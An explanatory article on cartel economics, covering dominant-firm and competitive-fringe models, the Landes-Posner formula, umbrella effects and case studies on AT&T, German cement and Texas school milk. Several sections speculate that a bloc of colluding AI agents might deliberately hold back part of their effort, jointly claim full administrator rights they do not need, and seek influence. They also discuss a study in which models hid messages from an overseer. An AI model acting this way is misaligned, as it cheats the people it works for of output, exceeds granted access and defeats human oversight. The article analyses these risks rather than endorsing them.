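# Outside entry, competitive fringes and the umbrella effect: can newcomers keep a collusive bloc in check?

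## What is a collusive bloc, and who stands outside it?

A cartel is a group of sellers that agree to raise prices or restrict output. Some cartels fix prices, while others divide up regions or customers, or rig bids at auctions. Most countries now outlaw them. A collusive bloc is any group, including a group of AI agents, whose members act together to worsen the terms they offer others. An outsider is a supplier that does not belong to the bloc, whether it was already in business when the bloc formed or entered later. Economists have long studied how far outsiders limit what a cartel can charge, and the same question now arises for groups of AI agents.

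### How a cartel earns its margin

A seller's margin is the price of a unit minus the cost of making it. Competition drives this margin towards zero. Suppose every seller can make a unit for 10, and the number of units buyers take is 100 minus the price, so they buy 70 units at a price of 30 and 40 units at a price of 60. As long as the price is above 10, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, so the price falls towards 10. Buyers then take about 90 units, and sellers earn almost no margin.

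If the same sellers instead form a cartel and put a total of only 45 units on sale, buyers bid the price up to 55, and the cartel earns 45 on each unit, or 2,025 in all. No other quantity earns more. Selling 50 units at 50 each, or 40 units at 60 each, would bring a profit of 2,000. Buyers who would have paid more than 10 but less than 55 go without.

Real cartels rarely achieve anything like that. Levenstein and Suslow's reference entry *Cartels* cites a 2005 survey by Connor and Lande that found a median overcharge of about 25%. Makers of generic drugs in the United States raised prices by 50% on average, according to the American Economic Association's *Market entry as antidote to collusion* (2025), in what became the largest price-fixing case in the country's history.

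How much a cartel gains from a higher price depends on elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity demanded or supplied when the price changes by one per cent. *Price Elasticity of Demand and Price Elasticity of Supply* (2024), from an OpenStax economics textbook, gives an example with a demand elasticity of 0.45, so a 10% price rise reduces the number of units sold by 4.5%. A cartel facing those buyers would take in about 5% more revenue while producing less. With an elasticity of 2, the same price rise would reduce units sold by 20% and revenue by 12%. The elasticity of supply also matters, because it measures how much outsiders expand output when the price rises.

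### Why the margin attracts other sellers

At a price of 55, the temptation to sell more begins inside the cartel. Say it has ten equal members, each making 4.5 units. A member that secretly makes one unit more pushes the price down to 54, and its own profit rises from 202.5 to 242. The other nine lose 40.5 between them. Economists call this cheating, and cartels hold it down by threatening to end the arrangement. Levenstein and Suslow give the condition under which the threat works. If *n* members share a profit of Π in each period, and a cheat can grab the whole of Π once and gets nothing afterwards, a member keeps its word as long as

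Π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ Π,

where δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. For a cartel that expects to go on indefinitely this comes down to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With ten members, next period's profit has to be worth at least 90% of this period's. Patient members in a small group can hold together, and hasty members in a large one cannot.

An outsider has no share of the cartel's profit to lose, so this threat does not affect it. A firm whose cheapest unit costs 20 to make has no reason to sell at a price of 10, but at 55 it earns 35 on that unit, and it has not agreed to limit its output. Economists call it entry when such a firm starts selling. Andrew Dick, formerly an economist at the US Department of Justice, writes in Econlib's article on cartels that entry is very often the greatest threat a cartel faces, and that cheating breaks up somewhat fewer cartels than entry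 does. He names ocean shipping, oil and railroads as industries where entrants damaged cartels.

Many outsiders are price takers, meaning that each is too small to affect the price. OpenStax's *Perfect Competition and Why It Matters* gives the example of American corn farmers, who got an average of $5.47 a bushel in December 2021. A farmer who held out for $6.00 would have found no buyers. Price takers that sell alongside a bloc form a competitive fringe. No member of the fringe can force down the bloc's price alone, but together they may supply so much that little demand is left for the bloc.

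Whether outsiders enter depends on barriers to entry, which are costs or obstacles that newcomers face and that let incumbents keep prices above cost. In the generic drug case, regulatory approval was a clear barrier. Starc and Wollmann (2025) found in *Does Entry Remedy Collusion?* that entry rose substantially after the cartel formed, but most entrants had to wait two to four years for approval. Economists have disagreed for decades about what counts as a barrier. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that some scholars don't count an obstacle as a barrier if the incumbents had to overcome it too. Drug approval would not count under that definition, because the cartel's members had also needed it. But the wait still gave them years of high prices with few new rivals, so the broader definition is more useful here.

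According to Levenstein and Suslow, the most successful cartels also work to raise barriers to entry, for instance by lobbying for tariffs or by pooling patents so that newcomers cannot get the technology.

### What can become of an outsider

An outsider that enters the market can undercut the bloc by charging clearly less, taking its customers and forcing it to respond. Buyers gain most from this, and it is usually what people mean when they say a cartel "attracts competition".

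An outsider can instead shelter under the bloc's high price, which protects it as much as it protects the members, by charging the same or slightly less and keeping the margin. A Hoover Institution text on cartels describes new firms entering under the "price umbrella" that the cartel has put up. Sheltering still helps buyers somewhat, because every unit an outsider sells adds to supply and puts downward pressure on the price, but the sheltering firm profits from the bloc's survival.

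A newcomer can also join the bloc, or the bloc can drive it out. *Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) found both outcomes on sea routes where cartels of shipping lines dominated the trade between 1879 and 1929. The cartels formally admitted some new lines without conflict and started price wars against others. The lines they fought tended to be weak, with less money, less experience or fewer ships. Customers get cheap freight during a price war, but if the entrant gives up, they face the cartel's prices again. If the entrant joins the cartel instead, customers may not get even a temporary price cut.

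A single firm can pass through several of these stages. It might undercut the cartel for a year to get an offer to join. So a newcomer's arrival is by itself weak evidence of what buyers will pay later.

### Three kinds of AI collusion

Would outsiders restrain a bloc of AI agents, as they have sometimes restrained cartels? People use "AI collusion" for three situations, which differ in who colludes and who is harmed.

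In one of them the colluders are AI companies, acting as sellers. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint alleges that the four companies agreed to slow their improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion. The complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of the rival companies had publicly agreed. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied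 that there was no need to wait for one.

The alleged agreement would restrict quality, since subscribers would pay the same for models that improve more slowly. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own. It is for the court to decide whether there was an unlawful agreement, and the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns were fake. For the economic analysis, it matters only that the AI is the product. People run the companies, and the outsider would be another AI company that continued at full speed.

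Pricing algorithms that collude for their owners are a separate matter. Tenants in the United States accused landlords and the software firm RealPage of conspiring to inflate rents. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359.9 million for people who rented in buildings licensed for RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. A federal court has since approved the deal, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

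The tenants alleged a conspiracy among businesses, but pricing algorithms may collude without one. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a pricing system can learn that collusion is profitable even if its developers never intended it to. Its example is the German petrol market, where many stations began to use adaptive pricing software in 2017. Assad and colleagues linked the software to margins 28% higher where two stations competed, and 9% higher across all markets with more than one station. In both the rental and the petrol case, the extra money goes to the owner of the property or the pump, so an outsider is a landlord or petrol station that sets its prices independently.

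The last situation, and the most important for what follows, is one in which a group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, might act together to worsen the terms on which humans get the agents' work. The gain would serve the agents' own goals, and their owners could be among the losers. Hammond and colleagues define collusion broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and treat it as one of three ways in which groups of these systems can fail, along with miscoordination and conflict. Many safety methods use one AI system to check another, and one of their worries is that these methods may stop working if the two cooperate.

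When the survey came out in February 2025, nearly all the research on this was speculative or confined to simple settings. One of the more concrete results it reports is from an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, in which one language model had to pass a secret to another without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18%. Those models are now several generations old, and later ones may well do better. But the experimenters had told the models to hide the message, so the result shows that they could do it, not whether agents would do it unasked. Research has continued since, for instance with *Colosseum* (2026), on auditing groups of cooperating agents for collusion.

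Hammond and colleagues also note that members of an ordinary cartel are rivals who would each like to cheat, whereas AI agents might all want the same thing, in which case none would gain by cheating. Such a bloc would lack one of the two weaknesses that bring cartels down, so keeping it in check would depend more on entry by outsiders.

### What "price" means for a bloc of AI agents

When a company pays to use AI agents, the money goes to the developer. But the agents themselves could increase what humans give up, besides money, to get a given amount of work done.

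Colluding agents might hold back some of their output, delivering nine-tenths of what they can produce and spending the rest of the computing time on their own projects. They might also demand more access than they need. Suppose several dozen agents maintain a firm's software, and each could do its job with permission to read a few files. If they all report that the job requires full administrator rights, the firm has nobody to tell it otherwise and will probably grant them. Or the agents might seek influence, say over which models the firm buys next. In each case, the margin is the difference between these terms and the terms on which competing agents would have done the same work.

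The other terms also carry over, though less exactly. Elasticity becomes how much work people do themselves, or leave undone, when what the agents offer gets worse. The cost of training a capable model is an obvious barrier to entry. The analogy is weaker for detection, because a buyer can see a price, whereas a firm whose agents all hold back a tenth of their effort may never find out. An outsider would be useful to that firm even if it served only as a comparison.

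Such an outsider could be a newly trained model that has had no dealings with the bloc. It could also be an agent built on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so no bloc controls the only copy. Or humans could commission a rival. For example, a government might pay for a model to do the work that the bloc is withholding.

Any of these might undercut the bloc by doing the firm's maintenance without demanding the administrator rights, or might notice what the other agents are getting and ask for nearly as much. The bloc might win the newcomer over, or offer humans excellent terms for a while, until nobody saw a reason to keep paying for the alternative. With the shipping lines, one could assume that an entrant wanted profit and predict much of its behavior from that. A new model's aims depend on how people trained it. It may be indifferent to everything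 the bloc can offer, or it may share the bloc's aims from the start and so never really be an outsider.

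## How far can a bloc raise its price when outsiders can also supply?

The cartel that charged 55 in the last section had the market to itself. Economists use the model of a dominant firm with a competitive fringe to work out what such a cartel could charge if other firms supplied the same product. The dominant "firm" can be a cartel or any other bloc that agrees on one price. The bloc sets its price first, and the outsiders then decide how much to sell at that price.

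### What outsiders leave for the bloc

Suppose the outsiders' cheapest unit costs 20 to make and each further unit costs 1 more than the last. An outsider that takes the price as given makes every unit that costs less than the price, and no others. The outsiders' supply curve, which gives the total quantity they supply at each price P, is therefore P − 20. They supply nothing at a price of 20, 15 units at a price of 35, and 35 units at a price of 55.

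If the bloc goes on charging 55, buyers still want 45 units, but they get 35 of them from outsiders. The bloc sells ten, and its profit drops from 2,025 to 450. To find a better price it needs to know its residual demand, meaning what remains for it to sell at each price after the outsiders have sold their output:

(100 − P) − (P − 20) = 120 − 2P

Without outsiders, the bloc lost one unit of sales each time it raised the price by 1. Now it loses two, because one buyer gives up and another goes to an outsider. Raising the price by 1 earns it an extra 1 on each of the 120 − 2P units it still sells, and costs it the margin of P − 10 on the two units it loses. The best price is the one at which the gain and the loss balance:

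120 − 2P = 2 × (P − 10), so P = 35

At a price of 35, the bloc sells 50 units and earns 25 on each, for a profit of 1,250, while the outsiders sell 15 units. Buyers are much better off than at 55, though they still pay three and a half times the bloc's cost. The bloc could drive out the outsiders by charging 20, but it would then sell 80 units at a profit of 10 each and earn only 800.

*The History of the Static Equilibrium Dominant Firm Price Leadership Model* (Schenzler, Siegfried and Thweatt, 1992) traces this reasoning to a seminar that Karl Forchheimer gave in 1906. George Stigler put it into its textbook form in 1940. According to *Leader, Or Just Dominant?* (von der Fehr, 2010), Ragnar Frisch had taught nearly the same model in Oslo in 1932 and 1933 but never presented it to economists outside his lectures.

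### When outsiders can supply more

If the outsiders supply twice as much at every price, adding two units for each 1 by which the price exceeds 20, residual demand becomes 140 − 3P. The bloc's best price falls to about 28.3 and its profit to about 1,008. If outsiders can make any number of units at 20 each, no buyer will pay the bloc more than 20, so it charges that or slightly less and earns about 800.

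| Outsiders' supply | Price | Bloc sells | Outsiders sell | Bloc's share of sales | Bloc's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 45 | 0 | 100% | 2,025 |
| P − 20 | 35 | 50 | 15 | 77% | 1,250 |
| 2 × (P − 20) | 28.3 | 55 | 16.7 | 77% | 1,008 |
| Unlimited at 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100% | 800 |

*Luck Out or Outpay?* (2025) explains that the answer depends heavily on whether outsiders' costs rise as they expand. If their costs are constant, their price is a ceiling that a dominant seller cannot raise by holding back its own output. If their costs rise, each unit the seller holds back sends a buyer to outsiders who are already producing at higher cost, which raises their price too. The bloc can therefore still get 35 from buyers when the outsiders' cheapest unit costs only 20.

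The ceiling can hold even when outside supply is limited. If outsiders added seven units for each increase of 1 in the price, that would be enough to keep the bloc's best price at 20, and the outsiders would sell nothing. The bloc would then earn less than half of what it could if no outsiders were able to supply, even though an observer would see no competitors.

### When the dominant seller is a cartel

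The analysis so far treats the bloc as one firm, but a cartel also has to give its members a reason to stay. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies an industry of *n* identical firms in which *k* form a cartel. The cartel's residual demand is D(p) − (*n* − *k*) × S(p), where D(p) is the quantity buyers want at price p and S(p) is the quantity each outsider supplies at that price. The cartel chooses the price that maximizes its profit and divides production equally among its members.

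They proved that an outsider always earns more than a member. Both sell at the same price, but the outsider makes every unit it can profitably sell at that price, while the member has to hold some back. In 1950, Stigler had already noticed the same thing about mergers, writing that a merger's promoter gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

Members may stay all the same, because when one of them leaves, the cartel is smaller and the price falls. A cartel of *k* firms is stable if a member that left would earn no more outside, and an outsider that joined would earn no more inside:

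π_out(*k* − 1) ≤ π_in(*k*) and π_in(*k* + 1) ≤ π_out(*k*)

Here π_in(*k*) is the profit of a member and π_out(*k*) that of an outsider when the cartel has *k* members. At least one cartel size meets both conditions when the number of identical firms is finite, but none does when there are infinitely many negligible firms, because one firm's departure then has no effect on the price.

A stable cartel can be very small, though. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' example, *n* firms face demand of *n*(1 − p) units, and making *q* units costs a firm ½*q*². The stable cartel size is then exactly three whenever there are four or more firms. With ten firms, the competitive price is 0.50. A cartel of all ten would charge 0.67, but a member that left would increase its profit by 18%. The stable cartel of three charges about 0.51, an increase buyers would hardly notice.

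The firms in this example cannot punish a member for leaving. If they could, a larger cartel might hold together.

### A formula for the margin

Nobody knows the exact supply and demand curves in a real market, but one can roughly estimate a bloc's most profitable margin from its market share and two elasticities. Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, derive this for a single dominant firm, and the same derivation applies to a bloc.

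Suppose the price goes up by 1%. Buyers reduce their purchases by ε_D per cent, where ε_D is the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. Outsiders increase their output by ε_R per cent, where ε_R is their elasticity of supply. If the bloc makes a fraction S of all sales, the outsiders make 1 − S, so the bloc loses sales equal to ε_D + (1 − S) × ε_R per cent of the whole market. As a percentage of its own sales the loss is larger, because those are only a fraction S of the market:

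ε_B = [ε_D + (1 − S) × ε_R] / S

This ε_B is the elasticity of residual demand. The same 1% rise brings the bloc an extra 1% of the price on the units it still sells, and costs it the whole margin on the ε_B per cent that it loses. At the best price these are equal, so P = ε_B × (P − c), where c is the bloc's unit cost. Rearranged:

(P − c) / P = S / [ε_D + (1 − S) × ε_R]

Economists call the left-hand side the Lerner index. It is zero when the price equals cost and approaches one as cost becomes a negligible part of the price. The full formula is named after William Landes and Richard Posner, who set it out in a 1981 article on antitrust cases.

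The formula gives the right answer for the bloc that charges 35. That bloc sells 50 of the 65 units, so its market share, S, is 0.77. At that price, the elasticity of demand is 35/65, or 0.54, and the outsiders' elasticity of supply is 35/15, or 2.33. Then 0.77 / (0.54 + 0.23 × 2.33) is about 0.71, which matches the bloc's margin of 25 divided by its price of 35.

The elasticity of outside supply often matters more than the bloc's market share. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, a bloc with 90% of sales would maximize its profit with a margin of 60% of the price when outsiders' supply elasticity is 10. For a bloc with only 60% of sales, the most profitable margin would be 86% if outsiders' supply elasticity were 0.5.

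In the running market, the outsiders sell 15 units at a price of 35. If their factories could not make more than 15 at any price, they would still sell 15, but the bloc could raise its price without losing any more buyers to them, and its best price would be 47.5. Likewise, a bloc of AI agents is restrained by how much more work an independent model could take on if the bloc's terms got worse, and it may matter little that few people currently use that model.

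Market share can also mislead because it depends on the price, as Kaplow and Shapiro warn. In an extreme example from the running market, the bloc that kept charging 55 after outsiders arrived had 22% of sales. It looked weak only because it was charging far too much. The formula holds only at the bloc's best price.

### How much power did AT&T have?

A 1982 court order made the American telephone company AT&T give up its local networks. AT&T kept its long-distance business, and economists spent the next decade arguing over how much power it had to set prices there. Kahai, Kaserman and Mayo (1996), in *Is the "Dominant Firm" Dominant?*, used the formula to estimate that power.

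They could not measure AT&T's residual demand directly, because that required events that changed AT&T's costs but not its rivals', and all the companies bought much the same inputs at much the same prices. So they estimated its parts separately, using data from 38 quarters between 1984 and 1993.

One equation related the price of calls to the rivals' output, the fee they paid to use local networks, and the share of telephone lines from which customers could reach them without dialling extra digits. The other related the price to the total volume of calls, income, the price of local service, and the number of households with a telephone. Since price and quantity affect each other, the researchers estimated the two equations together.

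Kahai and colleagues estimated the rivals' elasticity of supply at 4.38 and the elasticity of demand at 0.49. AT&T carried 60% of the traffic at the end of 1993, which gives a Lerner index of 0.60 / (0.49 + 0.40 × 4.38), or 0.27. (The article prints 0.29, which does not fit its own figure of 3.73 for the elasticity of demand facing AT&T.) Measured by assets, AT&T's share was only about 40%, which lowers the index to 0.13. Kahai and colleagues compare these results with earlier estimates of 0.40 for a railroad cartel while it was succeeding and 0.59 for the aluminium industry between the world wars, and conclude that AT&T had no significant market power.

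In this calculation, the rivals' ability to expand accounts for nearly four-fifths of the restraint on AT&T. Other evidence also suggests that they could expand. Their number rose from about 170 in 1986 to 440 in 1993, and the new companies' traffic grew by roughly 20% a year.

The conclusion about market power is much less secure, because the elasticities are averages for the whole period but the 60% share comes from the end of it. With AT&T's average share of 72%, the index is 0.42.

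A bigger problem is who counts as an outsider. Kahai and colleagues treated MCI and Sprint as fringe firms, which they admit was a judgment. By 1993 MCI had 17.8% of the market by revenue and Sprint had 10%, which are rather large shares for firms assumed to have no effect on the price. Kahai and colleagues also report that AT&T, MCI and Sprint charged virtually identical prices for basic residential calls, and cite this as a sign that customers saw the services as the same. But one would also expect identical prices if the three were colluding, and Paul MacAvoy had argued in a 1995 article on tacit collusion in long-distance pricing that there was significant market power. If the three were one bloc, with roughly 88% of the market, the same elasticities would give an index of 0.87.

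The formula also assumes that the dominant firm chooses its own price, but regulators still influenced AT&T's. If they were holding it down, the index is too low. Kahai and colleagues reply that earlier studies found prices fell where regulators relaxed their control, so the error is probably small. Their estimate is decent evidence that outsiders in this market could grow quickly, but it does little to settle whether callers paid a competitive price.

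### The model in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by assigning sellers' costs and setting the rules themselves. In *How Applicable is the Dominant Firm Model of Price Leadership?*, Rassenti and Wilson (2004) set up laboratory markets with one dominant seller and a fringe. They compared two sets of trading rules, and in the auctions they also compared a fringe that could expand easily with one that could not.

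The model did not predict both price and quantity correctly in any of these settings. When sellers posted take-it-or-leave-it prices, the dominant seller often produced more than predicted and sometimes charged much more. In sealed-offer auctions where the fringe could not easily expand, the dominant seller produced the predicted quantity, but the price was higher than predicted. When the fringe could easily expand, the dominant seller produced more than predicted, and prices varied widely around the predicted level.

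In the auctions with an inelastic fringe, if the dominant seller sold the predicted amount at a price above the prediction, the fringe can have sold no more than predicted, because buyers don't buy more at a higher price. Yet the higher price should have led the fringe to sell more. A bloc facing outsiders who respond this weakly to price could charge more than the formula implies.

An outsider may help buyers even when the model does not predict the exact price. In *Exclusionary Bundling and the Effects of a Competitive Fringe*, Caliskan, Porter and colleagues ran markets with posted prices in which a dominant seller could bundle its product with another. Adding a fringe seller made buyers better off and sellers as a group worse off.

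### Where the model breaks down

The bloc in the model announces a price and sticks to it, but von der Fehr points out that it would often prefer to change the price later. Suppose the bloc has announced a price of 35 and the outsiders have produced their 15 units. The bloc could then raise its profit from 1,250 to 1,406 by cutting its output from 50 to 37.5 and letting the price rise to 47.5. Outsiders who expect this produce more than 15 units from the start. If neither side can commit, the price in this example settles at about 43.3, so buyers pay more than 35 and the bloc earns 1,111 instead of 1,250.

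The original model suits a bloc whose output is hard to change, for instance because it has already built its factories. *Quantity-setting games with a dominant firm* supports this by showing that the price comes very close to the model's when a large firm has to choose its output first and very many tiny firms follow. But a bloc that can revise its offer every hour has no obvious way to commit itself, so von der Fehr's version seems the better guide there.

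Outside capacity restrains a bloc less when one large company owns it than when many small, independent suppliers do. If a single company owned all the outside capacity in the running example, it would hold some output back, because each extra unit it sold would lower the price of the rest. With the bloc still moving first, the price would be 41.7 instead of 35. The bloc would earn 1,504 instead of 1,250, and the large outsider would also earn more than the small ones did combined.

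All firms in the model also sell the same product. When products differ, Kaplow and Shapiro use the diversion ratio, which is the share of a firm's lost sales that goes to a particular rival when the firm raises its price. If two similar firms have margins equal to half their prices and the diversion ratio is 0.5, a single owner of both would charge 25% more than they do as competitors. If the ratio is 0.1, the owner would charge less than 3% more, because the two firms hardly competed before. An outsider whose product is a poor substitute may therefore do little to hold down the bloc's price, even if it has plenty of spare capacity.

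The smooth supply curve is another simplification, since real outsiders run out of factories, staff or computers. Normann and Fonseca varied the capacity of sellers in experimental markets with two or three firms. Prices fell as capacity rose, but by less than the standard theory predicts, so even outsiders with spare capacity may restrain prices less than expected. The model also leaves out changes in capacity over time, such as when a bloc charges less today to slow the outsiders' growth, or when oil producers use up their reserves.

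Some outsiders, such as a public service with a fixed price, respond to extra demand with queues instead of higher prices. *Luck Out or Outpay?* studies a private seller that competes with such a service. When the private seller supplies less, more people turn to the public option and it becomes harder to get, so those who can afford to will pay the private seller more. The low public price does not cap the private price, because many buyers cannot get served at the public price.

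## Why do outsiders raise their own prices?

If the bloc's members in the running example competed with one another, the price would be 10, and the outsiders, whose cheapest unit costs 20 to produce, would sell nothing. When the bloc charges 35, the outsiders also charge 35 and sell 15 units, without any agreement. Economists call this rise in outsiders' prices and profits the umbrella effect. A cartel therefore also raises the price paid by people who never buy from it.

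### How the price rise spreads

When a bloc raises its price, some of its buyers order from outsiders instead. As Inderst, Maier-Rigaud and Schwalbe (2014) point out in *Umbrella Effects*, an outsider only has to notice this extra demand to raise its own price. It doesn't have to know that a cartel exists, or even that the bloc's price has gone up.

When the price rises, a small outsider that takes the price as given makes more units, each costing more than the one before. In the market used as the running example, the last of the 15 units costs about 35 to make, so no outsider would supply it for less.

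A larger outsider, or one with a distinctive product, has some choice over what to charge. When the bloc raises its price, such an outsider will usually raise its own, even if its costs stay the same. Suppose it makes units for 10 each and sells 40 − 2*p* + P of them, where *p* is its own price and P is the bloc's. While the bloc charges 20, the outsider's best price is also 20, and it earns 200. If the bloc then charges 40 and the outsider stays at 20, the outsider's sales double and it earns 400. But at a price of 25 it would earn 450, selling fewer units at a higher margin. Its best price is always 15 + P/4, so it raises its price by a quarter of any increase in the bloc's.

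Some suppliers choose how much to produce and then accept whatever price that quantity brings. An outsider of this kind produces more when the bloc cuts back. Its extra output offsets part of the price rise, but usually not all of it, so the outsider sells more at a higher price.

### What makes the effect large or small

Outsiders' prices rise more when it is harder for them to expand. If the outsiders in the running example supplied twice as much at every price, the bloc's most profitable price would be 28.3, and the outsiders' customers would overpay by 18.3 per unit instead of 25.

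For a given increase in the bloc's price, Inderst and colleagues expect a larger umbrella effect if the outsiders' products are close substitutes for the bloc's, because more buyers switch. If the products are identical, everyone charges the same price, so the outsiders' prices rise as much as the bloc's. The effect also grows with the bloc's market share, because buyers who leave the bloc have fewer outsiders to choose from. A very large increase can even affect suppliers not normally considered competitors. If cement became expensive enough, for example, some builders would switch to timber, and timber merchants could charge more.

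Inderst and colleagues also calculated the size of the effect for a market of ten firms. A 2017 correction by Holler and Schinkel, also titled *Umbrella Effects*, showed that an error in the profit functions had distorted the numbers, but the general reasoning does not depend on them.

Close substitutes also make it harder for the bloc to raise its price. If outsiders with similar products and plenty of capacity kept their old prices, a bloc that added a large margin would lose too many customers to make the increase worthwhile. So when a cartel that covers only part of such a market keeps its price high, the outsiders must have raised theirs considerably too. Their increases help hold the cartel together, even if they have never spoken to its members.

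### Where the extra money goes

Buyers pay the outsiders 525 for 15 units that would have cost 150 if the bloc's members had competed, so they overpay by 375. Only 112.5 of this is surplus for the outsiders, meaning revenue above their production costs. The other 262.5 covers the outsiders' higher production costs, which average 27.5 per unit, compared with 10 for the bloc's members.

The umbrella therefore keeps higher-cost suppliers in business. If the bloc fell apart, the price would drop to 10 and all of these outsiders would have to stop producing. Anyone who measured competition by the number of independent suppliers would conclude that it had weakened, even though buyers would be paying less than a third of the old price.

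It also gives outsiders a stake in the bloc's survival. Their whole surplus of 112.5 depends on the bloc, so they have little reason to report it to the authorities or start a price war that might break it up.

Some firms that buy from outsiders still gain, though. Inderst and colleagues describe manufacturers that compete in one national market but have to buy a bulky input locally, some from a cartel and others from outsiders. The cartel's customers raise their prices and lose business to the outsiders' customers, who then need more of the input and have to pay more for it. The outsiders' customers usually still gain overall, because their rivals' costs have risen by more. Buyers of the finished goods pay more whichever manufacturer they choose.

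### Why a supplier with the same costs may stay out

D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an outsider earns more than a member with the same costs. In the running market, suppose the bloc has ten members, and each can make up to 10 units at a cost of 10 apiece. At a price of 35 the bloc sells 50 units, so every member leaves half its capacity idle and earns 125. If one member leaves and sells all 10 units it can make, the best price for the other nine falls to 32.5. The firm that left earns 225, and the nine that stayed earn 112.5 each. One of those nine could then raise its profit to 200 by leaving as well.

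The gain from leaving the cartel disappears if the other members respond by competing again. The temptation to leave also depends on how firms compete. Inderst and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when firms sell differentiated products and choose their prices, an outsider always has an incentive to join the cartel.

Firm size also matters. In Bos and Harrington's 2010 model, large firms are more inclined to join a cartel, while sufficiently small ones stay out, charge slightly less than the cartel and produce as much as they can. *Umbrella Pricing and Cartel Size* (Napel and Welter, 2023) reports that, in a data set of about 500 cartels with known market shares, roughly 60% left some suppliers outside.

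### The German cement cartel

From at least the early 1990s, German cement producers divided their market by quotas. The arrangement broke down in February 2002, when one member, Readymix, began supplying cement to its own concrete plants, which other members had been supplying. In *The Impact of Cartelization on Pricing Dynamics*, Hüschelrath and Veith (2011) studied about 340,000 transactions by 36 customers, some of whom had bought from outsiders. The data came from Cartel Damage Claims, which had an interest in the result because it buys customers' claims and sues the cartel.

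Hüschelrath and Veith compared prices before and after the cartel broke down, allowing for region, cement strength, the amount each customer bought and the level of construction activity. After rebates, outsiders had charged €15.91 a tonne more during the cartel than afterwards. For members the difference was only three cents larger, with a margin of error of about €5. The average price after rebates during the cartel was €77 a tonne, so both groups charged roughly a quarter more than they did later.

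Prices before rebates showed a very different pattern, falling by €19 for outsiders but only €9 for members, because the members preferred to offer larger rebates. Hüschelrath and Veith suggest that members did this partly because courts may use published prices, which leave out rebates, to estimate the damage, giving a former cartel member a reason to keep those prices high.

The study doesn't estimate what cement would have cost under normal competition. The producers argued in court that the breakdown had set off a price war, and if they were right, €15.91 overstates the umbrella effect. But the outsiders' prices followed the members' closely, which makes it unlikely that the outsiders had been holding prices down.

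### School milk in Texas

A study of milk auctions has the advantage of comparing places where the cartel was active with places where it was not. Every year, Texas school districts invited dairies to submit sealed bids to supply milk. The lowest bidder won and was paid its bid. In 1992 and 1993, nine dairies from around Dallas and Fort Worth settled with the state over accusations that they had rigged these auctions.

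In an auction like this, a higher bid brings more profit if it wins but is less likely to win. How high to go depends on the number of serious rivals. Suppose each bidder's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody knows the others' costs. With *n* bidders, the best bid for a firm with cost *c* is

*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*.

A dairy with a cost of 0.5 would bid 0.625 against three independent rivals. If those rivals form a cartel and pick one member at random to submit the cartel's only serious bid, the dairy should bid 0.75.

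Caoui (2021), in *A Study of Umbrella Damages from Bid-Rigging*, looked for this behavior in 1,034 auctions held between 1980 and 1992. The largest outsider, Pure Milk, had its main plant in Waco and did most of its bidding nearby, where there was no cartel. It placed about a tenth of its bids in five counties where it faced the cartel, and those bids were 6.2% higher, after allowing for factors such as the price of raw milk, the distance to the school district and the number of meals. Pure Milk didn't need to know about the cartel to raise its bids, because officials announced all the bids and the bidders' names when they opened the envelopes.

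Contracts averaged about $85,000 around Dallas and $19,000 around Waco, so the result depends on how well the analysis adjusts for contract size. When Caoui instead matched each of Pure Milk's bids against the cartel with its bids in the four most similar competitive auctions, the difference was 6.8%, but the estimate was less precise.

He then inferred each dairy's costs from the bids and simulated the same auctions without collusion. When Pure Milk won against the cartel, the district paid between 1.6% and 6.4% more than it would have without collusion. The overpayment per contract was at least 35% of what a district lost when the cartel won, and possibly just as large. The lower figures apply if the cartel always put forward its lowest-cost member, which would have been a tough opponent, and the higher ones apply if it chose at random.

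Collusion also raised the winning dairy's costs by 5.9%, or $2,337 per contract. The cartel inflated its bids more than Pure Milk did, so Pure Milk sometimes won contracts that a cartel member could have supplied at lower cost. The 262.5 spent on expensive production in the running example is the same kind of waste.

Different auction rules could have prevented much of this. *Bid Rigging and Umbrella Damages* (Asker, Caoui and colleagues, 2023) considers auctions in which the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. A firm then cannot do better than to bid its own cost, whether or not its rivals collude. If the cartel's lowest-cost member bids, a buyer who buys from an outsider pays the same as under competition. However, these rules also make cartels easier to run.

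Both studies find that outsiders raised their own prices in response to a cartel's high prices, but they cover only two industries, and the milk study follows a single outsider. Napel and Welter mention two other studies. One found large umbrella losses among German customers of a detergent cartel, and the other found signs of the umbrella effect in only some of the industries it examined.

### Whether the outsiders' customers can sue

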